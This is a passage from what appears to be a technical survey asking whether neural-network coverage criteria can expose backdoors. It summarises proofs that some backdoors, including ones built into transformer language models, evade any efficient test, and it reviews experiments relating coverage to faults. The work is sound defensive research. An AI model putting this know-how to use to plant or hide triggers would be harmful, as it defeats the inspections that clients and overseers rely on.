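Every neuron reaches 1, so NC is 100% at any threshold below 1. Every neuron also reaches both ends of its range, so k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) with k = 2 is 100%. The last two columns show that each neuron independently flips the decision. In each pair of tests, the other two neurons keep exactly the same values, as in classical MC/DC.

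The untested input is a payment with an invoice and a contract but no signature, and the network approves it. Every neuron takes a value that it already took in the tests, so the boundary criteria would not flag this input as unusual either.

The network has learned to approve whenever at least two of the three neurons are active, which matches the intended rule on seven of the eight possible inputs. The tester ran four tests, the minimum MC/DC allows for three conditions, and checked each one against a correct oracle. Those four tests bring the score to 100%, so it gives no reason to write a fifth.

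The planted branch in the door program had its own condition, but here the same three neurons produce both the right and wrong decisions. The criteria require tests to cover single neurons or pairs in adjacent layers, while the trigger is a combination of values that are individually ordinary. Experiments are needed to determine whether triggers in trained networks work this way.

### Obligations for combinations

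The four tests never activated h1 and h2 together, so a tester might also require every pair of neurons within a layer to take all four combinations of 0 and 1. Adding the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) meets all twelve of these obligations. The network correctly approves the first and refuses the second, but the tests still omit (1, 1, 0).

Criteria that require larger combinations of neuron values have the same problem. If each of the n neurons in a layer is either on or off, a test suite can leave out one complete pattern and still cover every combination of values for up to n − 1 neurons. This is because each such combination occurs in at least two complete patterns, so at least one of them is still in the suite. The suite would miss a backdoor that only the omitted pattern activates. To guarantee that such a backdoor is tested, a criterion has to require every complete pattern.

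Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if full coverage under the stronger one guarantees full coverage under the weaker one. They prove that neuron coverage (NC) is weaker than sign-sign coverage (SS). They place SS below "safety coverage", which requires a test for every on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons in the whole network. They call safety coverage computationally intractable and compare it to path coverage in ordinary software, where the tests must follow every route through the program.

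Even safety coverage would not rule out a hidden trigger. Inputs with the same on/off pattern can still get different labels, because the active neurons can take different values. For example, suppose a network has one neuron, max(0, x), and outputs the target class when this neuron's value exceeds 5. The tests x = −1 and x = 1 cover both patterns, off and on, without producing the target class, but x = 10 produces it.

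### How many patterns there are

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines an activation pattern as a list with one entry per hidden neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. A network with n hidden ReLU neurons therefore has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Each test produces exactly one pattern, so N tests cover at most N patterns. The 10,000 test images of MNIST could in principle cover all 8,192 patterns of 13 neurons, but not all 16,384 patterns of 14. The smallest MNIST network that Sun and colleagues tested has 152 hidden neurons, so it has up to 2¹⁵² patterns, or about 5.7 × 10⁴⁵.

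Real networks don't reach all of these patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that before training, the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. In their experiments, the bound also held during training. For a network with 152 neurons and two inputs, it gives 152², or 23,104 patterns, which a tester could cover. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 152⁷⁸⁴ is far larger than 2¹⁵², so for image networks of this size the bound doesn't rule out any of the 2¹⁵² possible patterns.

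Testing every possible trigger instead of every pattern is still unmanageable. A patch of 3 by 3 greyscale pixels with 8 bits each has 2⁷² possible settings, about 4.7 × 10²¹. At a million tests a second, trying them all in one fixed position would take about 150 million years. A tester may not need the exact setting, because a network that reacts to a white square may also react to a light grey one. How much this helps depends on the backdoor. Several that Souly and colleagues planted rarely responded to inputs that only resembled the trigger.

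### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

These counts rule out exhaustive testing, but a better test might need only a few inputs, or none if it could find the backdoor by inspecting the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient (polynomial-time) test can detect the backdoor.

In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers the network and keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details. The trigger is thus a small change to an existing input, and it can differ between inputs. The altered inputs resemble adversarial examples, but the company planted them, so they would exist even if an honestly trained network had no adversarial examples.

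Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to a particular honest training algorithm. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr(the test flags a backdoored network) − Pr(the test flags a clean network)| ≤ a negligible amount

Here "clean" means that the network comes from the honest algorithm. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the security parameter grows. The security parameter is a number that sets the size of the problem, much like the length of an encryption key. The theorems differ in what the tester may look at:

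| What the tester can use | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: submit an input, see the output | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights, architecture and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random, untrained weights | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Weights, architecture and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random, untrained weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

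One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and they are enough to build digital signatures. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on their difficulty for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Sparse principal component analysis involves finding a direction, using only a few coordinates, in which otherwise random data varies more than expected. Nobody has proved any of these hardness assumptions, but breaking the first two would break much of existing cryptography.

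#### When the tester can only submit queries

A tester who measures coverage looks inside the network, so the theorem on queries does not directly apply. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for the same construction, even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ without the key. A program that generates inputs to raise coverage would therefore almost certainly never produce a triggered one, even if it ran for as long as is practical. So we cannot infer from high coverage that a network has no trigger.

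The idle-structure inference, which treats elements that stay idle on clean tests as suspicious, still holds for this construction. The trigger contains a digital signature that only the key holder can produce, and part of the network checks for it. A neuron that activates only for a valid signature would stay idle on every test that anyone else could write. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor.

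*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar division for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. One published construction puts cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, and no efficient search can find the trigger even with access to those weights. However, the construction does not make the backdoored model look like a clean one.

#### When the tester can see the weights

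The theorems on visible weights refute both inferences, though for much narrower families of networks. In these networks, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker uses the honest training algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored network, unless the client also checked where the random numbers came from.

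The result assumes that the trained classifier does not place inputs extremely close to its decision boundary. In the cosine networks, the attacker also risks losing exclusive use of the backdoor, because the trigger is the same small addition to every input. Anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can subtract the two to recover the trigger.

To see how the theorem applies to coverage, suppose a tester runs a fixed set of clean images through each network and flags any network with an NC below 90%. This test takes a network and returns yes or no in polynomial time, so the theorem applies to it. If it flags 5% of clean networks, it must also flag 5% of backdoored ones, apart from a negligible difference. If 1% of this supplier's networks have a backdoor, then so do about 1% of the flagged networks and about 1% of the rest, so the tester learns nothing from the score about whether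 a network has a backdoor.

The same argument applies to NC, KMNC, SS, the number of idle neurons, any combination of these, and criteria that nobody has proposed yet, as long as the tester can compute the score efficiently and the tests do not come from someone who has the key. Covering all on/off patterns would fail the first condition, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the amount of computation required also makes it useless in practice.

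### Why ordinary poisoning is a different case

Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors exist, but a given backdoor may still be detectable. Theirs are undetectable because the attacker draws random numbers from a distribution built to imitate the honest one. An attacker who poisons training data takes no comparable step. The usual algorithm runs on different data, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network's weights or activations look like those of a clean network. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because earlier defences had found statistical traces of it.

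The family of networks also matters, because the proof for visible weights needs a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Both the tester and the attacker therefore know exactly what a clean network should look like, which gives the attacker a precise target to imitate. Training normally changes the weights in every layer, and no simple formula describes the result. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

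Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that, for poisoning specifically, defenders can reconstruct the rule that separates triggered from clean inputs, which he calls the verifier. The attacker's training procedure takes labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs and produces a network that tells them apart, so it is itself an algorithm for learning the verifier. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it again.

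The reconstruction is as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of clean ones, then

error of the reconstruction ≤ ε₁ × (share of triggered inputs) + ε₀ × (share of clean inputs)

With a miss rate of 5%, a false-firing rate of 1% and equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, the error is at most 3%. By the same argument, if no efficient algorithm can learn a verifier, poisoning cannot install it.

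Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two verifiers of the same form that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction improved together. But both stayed at chance level when the secret was a random key that made the verifier as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem is to solve.

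This theorem is of little use to a tester who relies on coverage. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone searching for an unknown trigger lacks. It is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor is present. It also excludes attackers who edit weights directly or optimise the poisoned inputs against the verifier. The theorem removes one reason to think that poisoned networks can't be analysed, but it doesn't show that a coverage score, or any other test that uses only clean inputs, can identify them.

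### Extensions to larger networks

Theorists have since gone beyond networks with a single hidden layer, but each time under less realistic assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) shows how to plant backdoors that stay undetectable when the tester has the weights and the architecture, and extends the idea to language models. For neural networks, it assumes that the supplier first applies indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. A company might do this to protect trade secrets, but the known methods are far too slow for practical use. The theorem compares backdoored networks with clean networks that are also obfuscated, so it does not apply to a supplier who delivers an ordinary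 trained network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid obfuscation and allow any number of layers. They impose three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that training leaves alone, and it compresses n input values into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers never turn a small change into a very large one, or a large change into a very small one.
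- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

Under these conditions, a tester's probability of flagging a backdoored network differs from its probability of flagging a clean one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million input values compressed into 100, this is about 1%. The bound holds even for a tester with unlimited computing time, so even a criterion that took exponentially long to compute would fail here. An unlimited tester could find inputs that behave like triggered ones, but clean networks of this kind have such inputs too, so finding them would not show that a network is backdoored.

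The backdoor gives the attacker a secret vector that, when added to any input, changes the input a great deal but barely changes the output. Unlike a typical backdoor, it does not flip a label. The danger is that a system treats a heavily altered input as if it were the original. Without the vector, finding any pair of inputs that differ so much but have such similar outputs is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

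Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the earlier result for cosine networks, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not check whether an outsider could make equally good adversarial examples without the secret key. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider can make better ones. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no advantage.

They mention two other constructions from 2026 that aim at more practical image classifiers. One works on already trained classifiers and comes with a proof that it resists efficient tests. The evidence for the other is that it withstood several existing defences. Both rely on different assumptions from theirs, and neither shows that ordinary data poisoning leaves no trace.

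### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also wait for an attacker to use the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class, for example all decision trees up to a certain size.
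2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger in step 2 is essential, because if attackers could choose the trigger, they could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results below don't apply directly in practice.

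With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of success is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε and never below one half. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can therefore win reliably only when ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, is far smaller than 1/d. The defence learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs. Those outputs rarely include altered ones, so the new function will probably give the original output on the trigger. The defence detects the trigger because the suspect function gives a different output.

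The same idea works in polynomial time for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence of this kind works for all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Neural networks can compute anything that these circuits can, so the same limit applies to neural networks in general. A defence could still work for the networks that training usually produces.

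Christiano and colleagues prove one positive result about structure, which applies to decision trees. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about the bits of the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that takes k questions to reach receives only one input in 2ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs go more than 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a leaf that few inputs reach, so the defender only needs to check how deep the given input went. This is a rigorous version of the idle-structure inference, but the defender must already have an input that contains the trigger. The proof also depends on the simple geometry of trees, and there is no corresponding theorem for idle neurons.

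Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, even if the backdoor is undetectable. Whether this works depends on the true labels of the task, not on the network, which the attacker may have designed. The defender only needs to query the network, not measure its neurons.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detection method can work against all attackers without some assumption about them, unless the set of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios. A coverage-based method can work only if the trigger activates neurons that clean inputs leave idle, or drives neurons outside the range that clean inputs produce.

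## Experiments on whether coverage tracks faults in image networks

Even if no theorem ties coverage to hidden triggers, coverage could be a useful rule of thumb if test suites with higher coverage tend to expose more faults. Several groups tested whether they do between 2019 and 2022, mostly on image classifiers. The correlations they found were usually weak or varied between networks, and they depended heavily on what counted as a fault. These experiments cover only the first generation of criteria. Researchers have since proposed newer ones, such as NLC, and moved on to language models.

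### The early evidence

DeepXplore, DeepGauge and DeepHunter all reported results that seemed to connect coverage with faults. According to *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), DeepXplore found that neuron coverage (NC) was a better measure than code coverage and that raising it tended to make the test images more diverse. DeepGauge added adversarial examples made with standard attacks to an ordinary test set, and coverage rose on most of its criteria. Kim, Feldt and Yoo evaluated surprise coverage in much the same way. Xie and colleagues counted the misclassified images that DeepHunter produced.

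These results make it hard to tell what coverage itself contributed. A tool that keeps altering images until the network fails will find failures whether or not coverage guides it. In the DeepGauge and surprise coverage experiments, the enlarged test sets had twice as many images as the originals, which alone would raise coverage.

### Suite size as a confounder

Adding a test can never lower coverage, and larger suites usually find more faults. Coverage and faults will therefore rise together across suites of different sizes, even if coverage reflects only the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared suites of equal size for Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness.

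Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that the earlier comparisons could be misleading. They measured k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) for a ResNet-20 network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then doubled the test suite in two ways.

| Test suite | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| the same images plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 63.83% |
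| the same images plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |

Looking only at the first two rows, one would conclude that KMNC responds to adversarial examples. But ordinary images raised it slightly more.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the size of the test suites fixed. They used nine network-dataset pairs: six image classifiers, two networks that steer a car from camera images, and one that recognises spoken words. For each pair and each method of making adversarial examples, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs each, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

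They then ranked the suites by coverage and by the share of adversarial inputs, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues count a correlation of 0.4 or higher as moderate.

The table below sorts their coefficients by size. There are 29 combinations of network and attack, but only 25 for distance-based surprise coverage, because it does not work for steering networks. Likelihood-based surprise coverage estimates how densely the training activations lie around a test input.

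| Criterion | 0.4 or higher | Between −0.4 and 0.4 | −0.4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| TKNC, k = 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| KMNC, k = 1000 | 1 | 21 | 7 |
| NBC | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| SNAC | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 5 | 15 | 5 |

NC never reached even a moderate positive correlation. The correlations for TKNC and KMNC were more often clearly negative than clearly positive. For one steering network, the KMNC coefficient was −0.99 with both kinds of altered image, so a tester who picked the suite with the highest KMNC would almost always have picked one with very few altered images.

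Chen and colleagues explain the poor results by arguing that adversarial examples lie in much the same regions as ordinary inputs, so the criteria can't separate them. This would explain coefficients near zero, but not the strongly negative ones, which mean that the criteria do separate the two and score ordinary inputs higher.

Sign-sign coverage (SS) was too slow for the full experiment, so Chen and colleagues tried it with only one network, one attack and 200 suites. They got a correlation of −0.54, which is very little evidence about SS but gives no reason to expect better results from it.

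### Adversarial examples and natural mistakes

An adversarial example is an unusual kind of fault because someone has to calculate it from the network. Testers usually also want to know which ordinary images the network misclassifies. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with suites of ordinary inputs only, and correlated coverage with the share that the network misclassified.

Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 showed no statistically significant correlation, 13 showed a weak positive correlation, and three showed a negative one. No coefficient was above 0.20.

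Part of the explanation is that these suites contain similar numbers of mistakes. The LeNet-5 network in the study classifies 98.68% of its test images correctly, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 mistakes, typically give or take four. VGG-19 classifies only 64.73% of its ImageNet photographs correctly and makes about 353 mistakes per suite, typically give or take 15. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the share of adversarial inputs could range from nearly none to nearly all. Random samples of the same ordinary images give a criterion much less variation to predict, so these low correlations are weaker evidence against coverage than they seem.

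Counting mistakes also has a flaw as a measure of faults. If a network confuses a certain style of 4 with a 9, a hundred such images reveal only one problem. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count distinct problems instead:

1. They collected the training and test images that the network misclassified.
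2. They ran each image through VGG-16, a separate image network, to get a list of 512 numbers describing its content, and added the true label and the network's wrong one.
3. They grouped images with similar descriptions into clusters, leaving out the ones that fitted nowhere.
4. They counted each cluster as one fault. A suite found the fault if it contained at least one image from the cluster.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check whether the clusters captured different problems, they retrained two of the networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested them on the rest of that cluster. Averaged over the ten largest clusters, accuracy on the held-out images rose from zero to 67% for one network and 69% for the other. On the other clusters, it reached only 28% and 30%. The clusters therefore overlap somewhat but seem to capture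 different problems.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six network-dataset pairs. With seven coverage criteria, this made 210 configurations. Coverage had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults in only 18 of them: five for KMNC, four for TKNC, three for likelihood-based surprise coverage, two each for NC, NBC and SNAC, and none for distance-based surprise coverage. At the 5% significance level they used, we would expect about five such results by chance.

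Some of the statistically significant results also contradict each other. For LeNet-1, SNAC's correlation with faults was −0.28 in suites of 100 images and 0.27 in suites of 200. There is no obvious reason why doubling the suite size should reverse the relationship, so at least one of these results is probably due to chance.

The same suites gave much more consistent results for geometric diversity, which does not use the tested network at all. It treats the VGG-16 description of each image as a vector and measures the volume that the vectors span:

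G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

Here S is the test suite and V is the matrix with one row per image. The rows for two nearly identical images point in almost the same direction, so the second adds hardly any volume. Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with faults in all 30 configurations.

The correlations were still modest, for example between 0.26 and 0.37 for LeNet-5 on MNIST. The comparison may also favour diversity somewhat, because both the diversity score and the fault clusters come from VGG-16 descriptions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images. Suites that covered more of these clusters did not contain more faults, so variety in general does not explain the result.

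They also compared geometric diversity with coverage directly and found a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 configurations. This seems to conflict with the DeepXplore team's observation that NC is higher for more varied images, though that team measured variety by pixel differences.

The study could have missed weaker but real relationships, because with 60 suites per configuration a correlation has to reach roughly 0.26 to be significant. Its digit classifiers had unusually low accuracy, at 84.5% and 87.85%. The study also omits SS, because the team could not reproduce its published results on one network and got errors on the others.

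### Judging a test suite and generating one

The experiments so far use coverage to judge test suites that researchers built without looking at their coverage scores. DeepXplore and DeepHunter instead use coverage as a target for generating new tests. A measure that works for judging suites can fail as a target. For example, a long bibliography may be a fair sign of a well-researched essay until students learn that length earns marks.

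Harel-Canada and colleagues studied generation. Their method starts from an adversarial attack and adds a term that rewards even activation within each layer:

minimise: (attack objective) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

When λ is zero, the method is the ordinary attack. Increasing λ gives more weight to activating inactive neurons, which raises NC. The team applied the method to batches of 100 images, balanced across classes, and varied the attack, the layer and λ. They generated 2,095 suites for eight networks trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs or road images. They counted a fault whenever the network got an altered image wrong.

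Eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds give 64 results. Only two show a strong positive correlation (0.7 or higher) between NC and faults, while 33 show a negative one. Another eight have no coefficient. Both strong correlations come from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same network and attack give a correlation of −0.67.

The figure of 33 overstates the case against NC because it includes many coefficients close to zero. Ten of the 64 coefficients are −0.3 or lower, and nine are 0.3 or higher. The ResNet56 network has five between 0.52 and 0.59. The results are therefore better evidence that NC is unreliable than that it is generally harmful.

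There is stronger evidence that pursuing coverage makes the altered images less likely to fool the network. With λ at zero, the network got 65% of them wrong on average. This fell steadily as λ increased, to 35% at the highest setting. Some decline is expected because the method has to activate neurons as well as fool the network, and almost any additional goal would have had a similar effect. But it does show that inputs which activate more neurons aren't automatically better at exposing faults.

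Raising NC also tended to make the images less natural. NC and realism were negatively related in 44 of 64 results, and only one result showed a strong positive relationship. This is a problem for the oracle, because the original label may no longer fit an unnatural image. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the objective when generating tests, though they do not claim that it is useless.

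Li and colleagues had already raised a related concern in a short 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In preliminary experiments on two datasets, they found adversarial examples in nearly all the regions into which the criteria divide a network's behaviour. A tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, and its success is probably due more to that search than to coverage.

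In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that coverage-driven generation uncovered fewer faults than a gradient-based attack and was less useful for making networks robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed this in a 2022 replication with a larger network and higher-resolution images. However, retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven tools had found, so those tools may reach some faults that a standard attack misses.

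### Comparing networks instead of test suites

If a network does well on a test suite with high coverage, one might also hope that the network itself is robust, meaning that small changes to an image rarely alter its answer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this with 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples.

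The study measured coverage with the same standard test images for all networks trained on a given dataset, so suite size was not a confounder. It estimated robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image must change before the network can be made to err.

NC had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one between SNAC and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

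Dong and colleagues also examined whether coverage helps to choose examples for retraining. For each set of adversarial examples, they measured how much adding it to the test set raised coverage, and how much more robust the network became after training on it. They found no positive correlation between the two. They suggest this may be because a programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software without changing the rest of the program, whereas retraining may produce a rather different network.

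This study provides less evidence about test suites than the others because it doesn't compare how many faults two suites find in the same network. Architectures also differ in their number of neurons and range of activations, which affect coverage regardless of robustness. In some comparisons, GoogLeNet networks showed the opposite pattern from the LeNet and VGG families. Dong and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the architecture and the dataset.

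### Why studies disagree about SNAC and surprise coverage

Chen and colleagues found that SNAC was the best of the five structural criteria they tested fully, and that likelihood-based surprise coverage was better still. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that neither did well. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the choice of fault. Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 show this, since only the inputs change while the network, criteria and suite size stay the same. The figures are correlations with the share of misclassified images.

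| Images in the suites | SNAC | Surprise coverage, likelihood-based |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary and FGSM | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ordinary and C&W | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ordinary and BIM | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| ordinary and JSMA | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| ordinary only | −0.03 | −0.05 |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image in a single step and, unlike the other three attacks, is not designed to keep the change small. SNAC counts neurons whose output exceeds its highest value in training, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the cruder FGSM images are more likely to push neurons past that value. SNAC's success here may therefore have more to do with how distorted the images are than with whether the network misclassifies them.

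Surprise coverage detects all four attacks on this network, but not ordinary images that the network misclassifies. An adversarial example can produce activations quite unlike those of the training data, but a misclassified ordinary image often resembles training images of the wrong class, so it may not look unusual.

Even with adversarial examples, the results for surprise coverage vary a lot between networks. The likelihood-based version reached at least 0.91 on MNIST, but it was negative for CIFAR-100 and close to zero for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues give two reasons:

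- The calculation compares a test with training examples of the label that the network predicts. If the network is often wrong, this is often the wrong comparison.
- On one network, many adversarial examples had high surprise values, but the values were so similar that they fell into just a few buckets, which kept the score low.

The upper limit of the buckets also matters. Chen and colleagues set it to the highest surprise value of any test input, including adversarial examples. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for FGSM images fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on MNIST, and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Presumably many adversarial examples were now above the limit and no longer counted. The limit is meant to exclude irrelevant images, such as an apple in a test of traffic signs, but there is no established way to choose it. Aghababaeyan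 and colleagues used limits recommended in earlier papers, so the two studies differ in how they set the limit as well as in which faults they count.

### What these experiments can say about backdoors

None of the networks in these studies had a planted trigger, but the experiments are still relevant to the high-coverage inference. People who rely on it often reason by analogy that because high coverage helps to find faults in general, it should also help to find backdoors. For the criteria and networks studied, there is little evidence that high coverage helps to find even ordinary faults, so a tester can't cite its record with them as a reason to trust it against backdoors.

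Coverage would not necessarily do as badly with triggers. Triggered inputs might be easier to pick out than natural mistakes, for instance if the trigger pushes some neurons above their training range, or harder, if the backdoor works through commonly active neurons. In the closest case in these experiments, Chen and colleagues blocked random parts of the camera image for the two steering networks. SNAC's correlations with the share of such images were 0.53 and 0.81. A blocked patch looks a little like a visible trigger, but nobody had trained these networks to respond to it. For changes in brightness, the correlations on the same two networks were −0.65 and 0.16, so the result does not carry over even to another simple alteration.

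A practical problem also prevents studies of this kind from measuring how well coverage detects triggers. They need suites that differ in how many faults they contain. If a tester draws 500 suites from a collection of clean images and runs them on a backdoored network, the number of triggered inputs is zero in every suite and so cannot be correlated with coverage. To find out whether coverage responds to a trigger, researchers have to plant one themselves and measure coverage on the same network with and without triggered inputs.

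These studies have no bearing on the idle-structure inference, because they correlate a score with faults without asking which neurons stayed idle.

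## Newer criteria and transformer language models

Most of the criteria in those experiments sort each activation into a few categories, such as active or inactive, and count the categories that the tests reach. They might have performed poorly because this discards too much information. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) make a similar argument in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* and propose a replacement called neural coverage (NLC). They presented it in 2023 at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

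### Measuring layers instead of neurons

Yuan and colleagues object to treating a neuron like a program statement. A neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the output, and the neurons in a layer process the same features jointly, so their activations are often correlated. Their criterion, NLC, therefore measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together.

For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance of its activation from its mean. For two neurons, it is the covariance, the average product of their distances from their means. The covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. NLC adds up the absolute values of all variances and covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons m, and sums the results over all layers:

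NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Here cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. In the network with four neurons, A had activations of 3, 0 and 1 on the three tests, and B had activations of 5, 4 and 5. Their variances are 1.56 and 0.22, and their covariance is 0.44, which counts twice. The first layer's score is (1.56 + 0.22 + 2 × 0.44)/4, or about 0.67. The second layer's score is 0.5, so NLC is about 1.17. NLC does not require the tester to choose a threshold or a number of sections.

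To check whether NLC reflects the variety of a test suite, Yuan and colleagues built two suites from noisy copies of just 100 test images, one as large as the original test set and the other ten times as large. They argued that a good measure should rank the original suite first, the larger noisy suite second and the smaller one last. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data for a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10.

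| Criterion | Original test set | Noisy copies, ten times the size | Noisy copies, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| SNAC | 0% | 2.62% | 0.97% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC produced the expected order here, and it did so for all six image classifiers and a small text model. The older criteria mostly scored the largest suite highest.

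NLC also did well as a guide for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues altered images for up to six hours or 10,000 rounds, keeping only those that raised the chosen criterion. With NLC, ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images kept, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random alteration and 1,063 of 1,817 for NC. With KMNC, the tool kept no images. But Xie and colleagues had raised KMNC a great deal with a similar tool, so some of the differences may come from the set-up.

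### Objections to NLC

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) consider the generation experiment well designed but argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, introduced surprise coverage, one of the criteria NLC was meant to improve on, but the paper's main objections are mathematical and anyone can check them.

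First, adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests.

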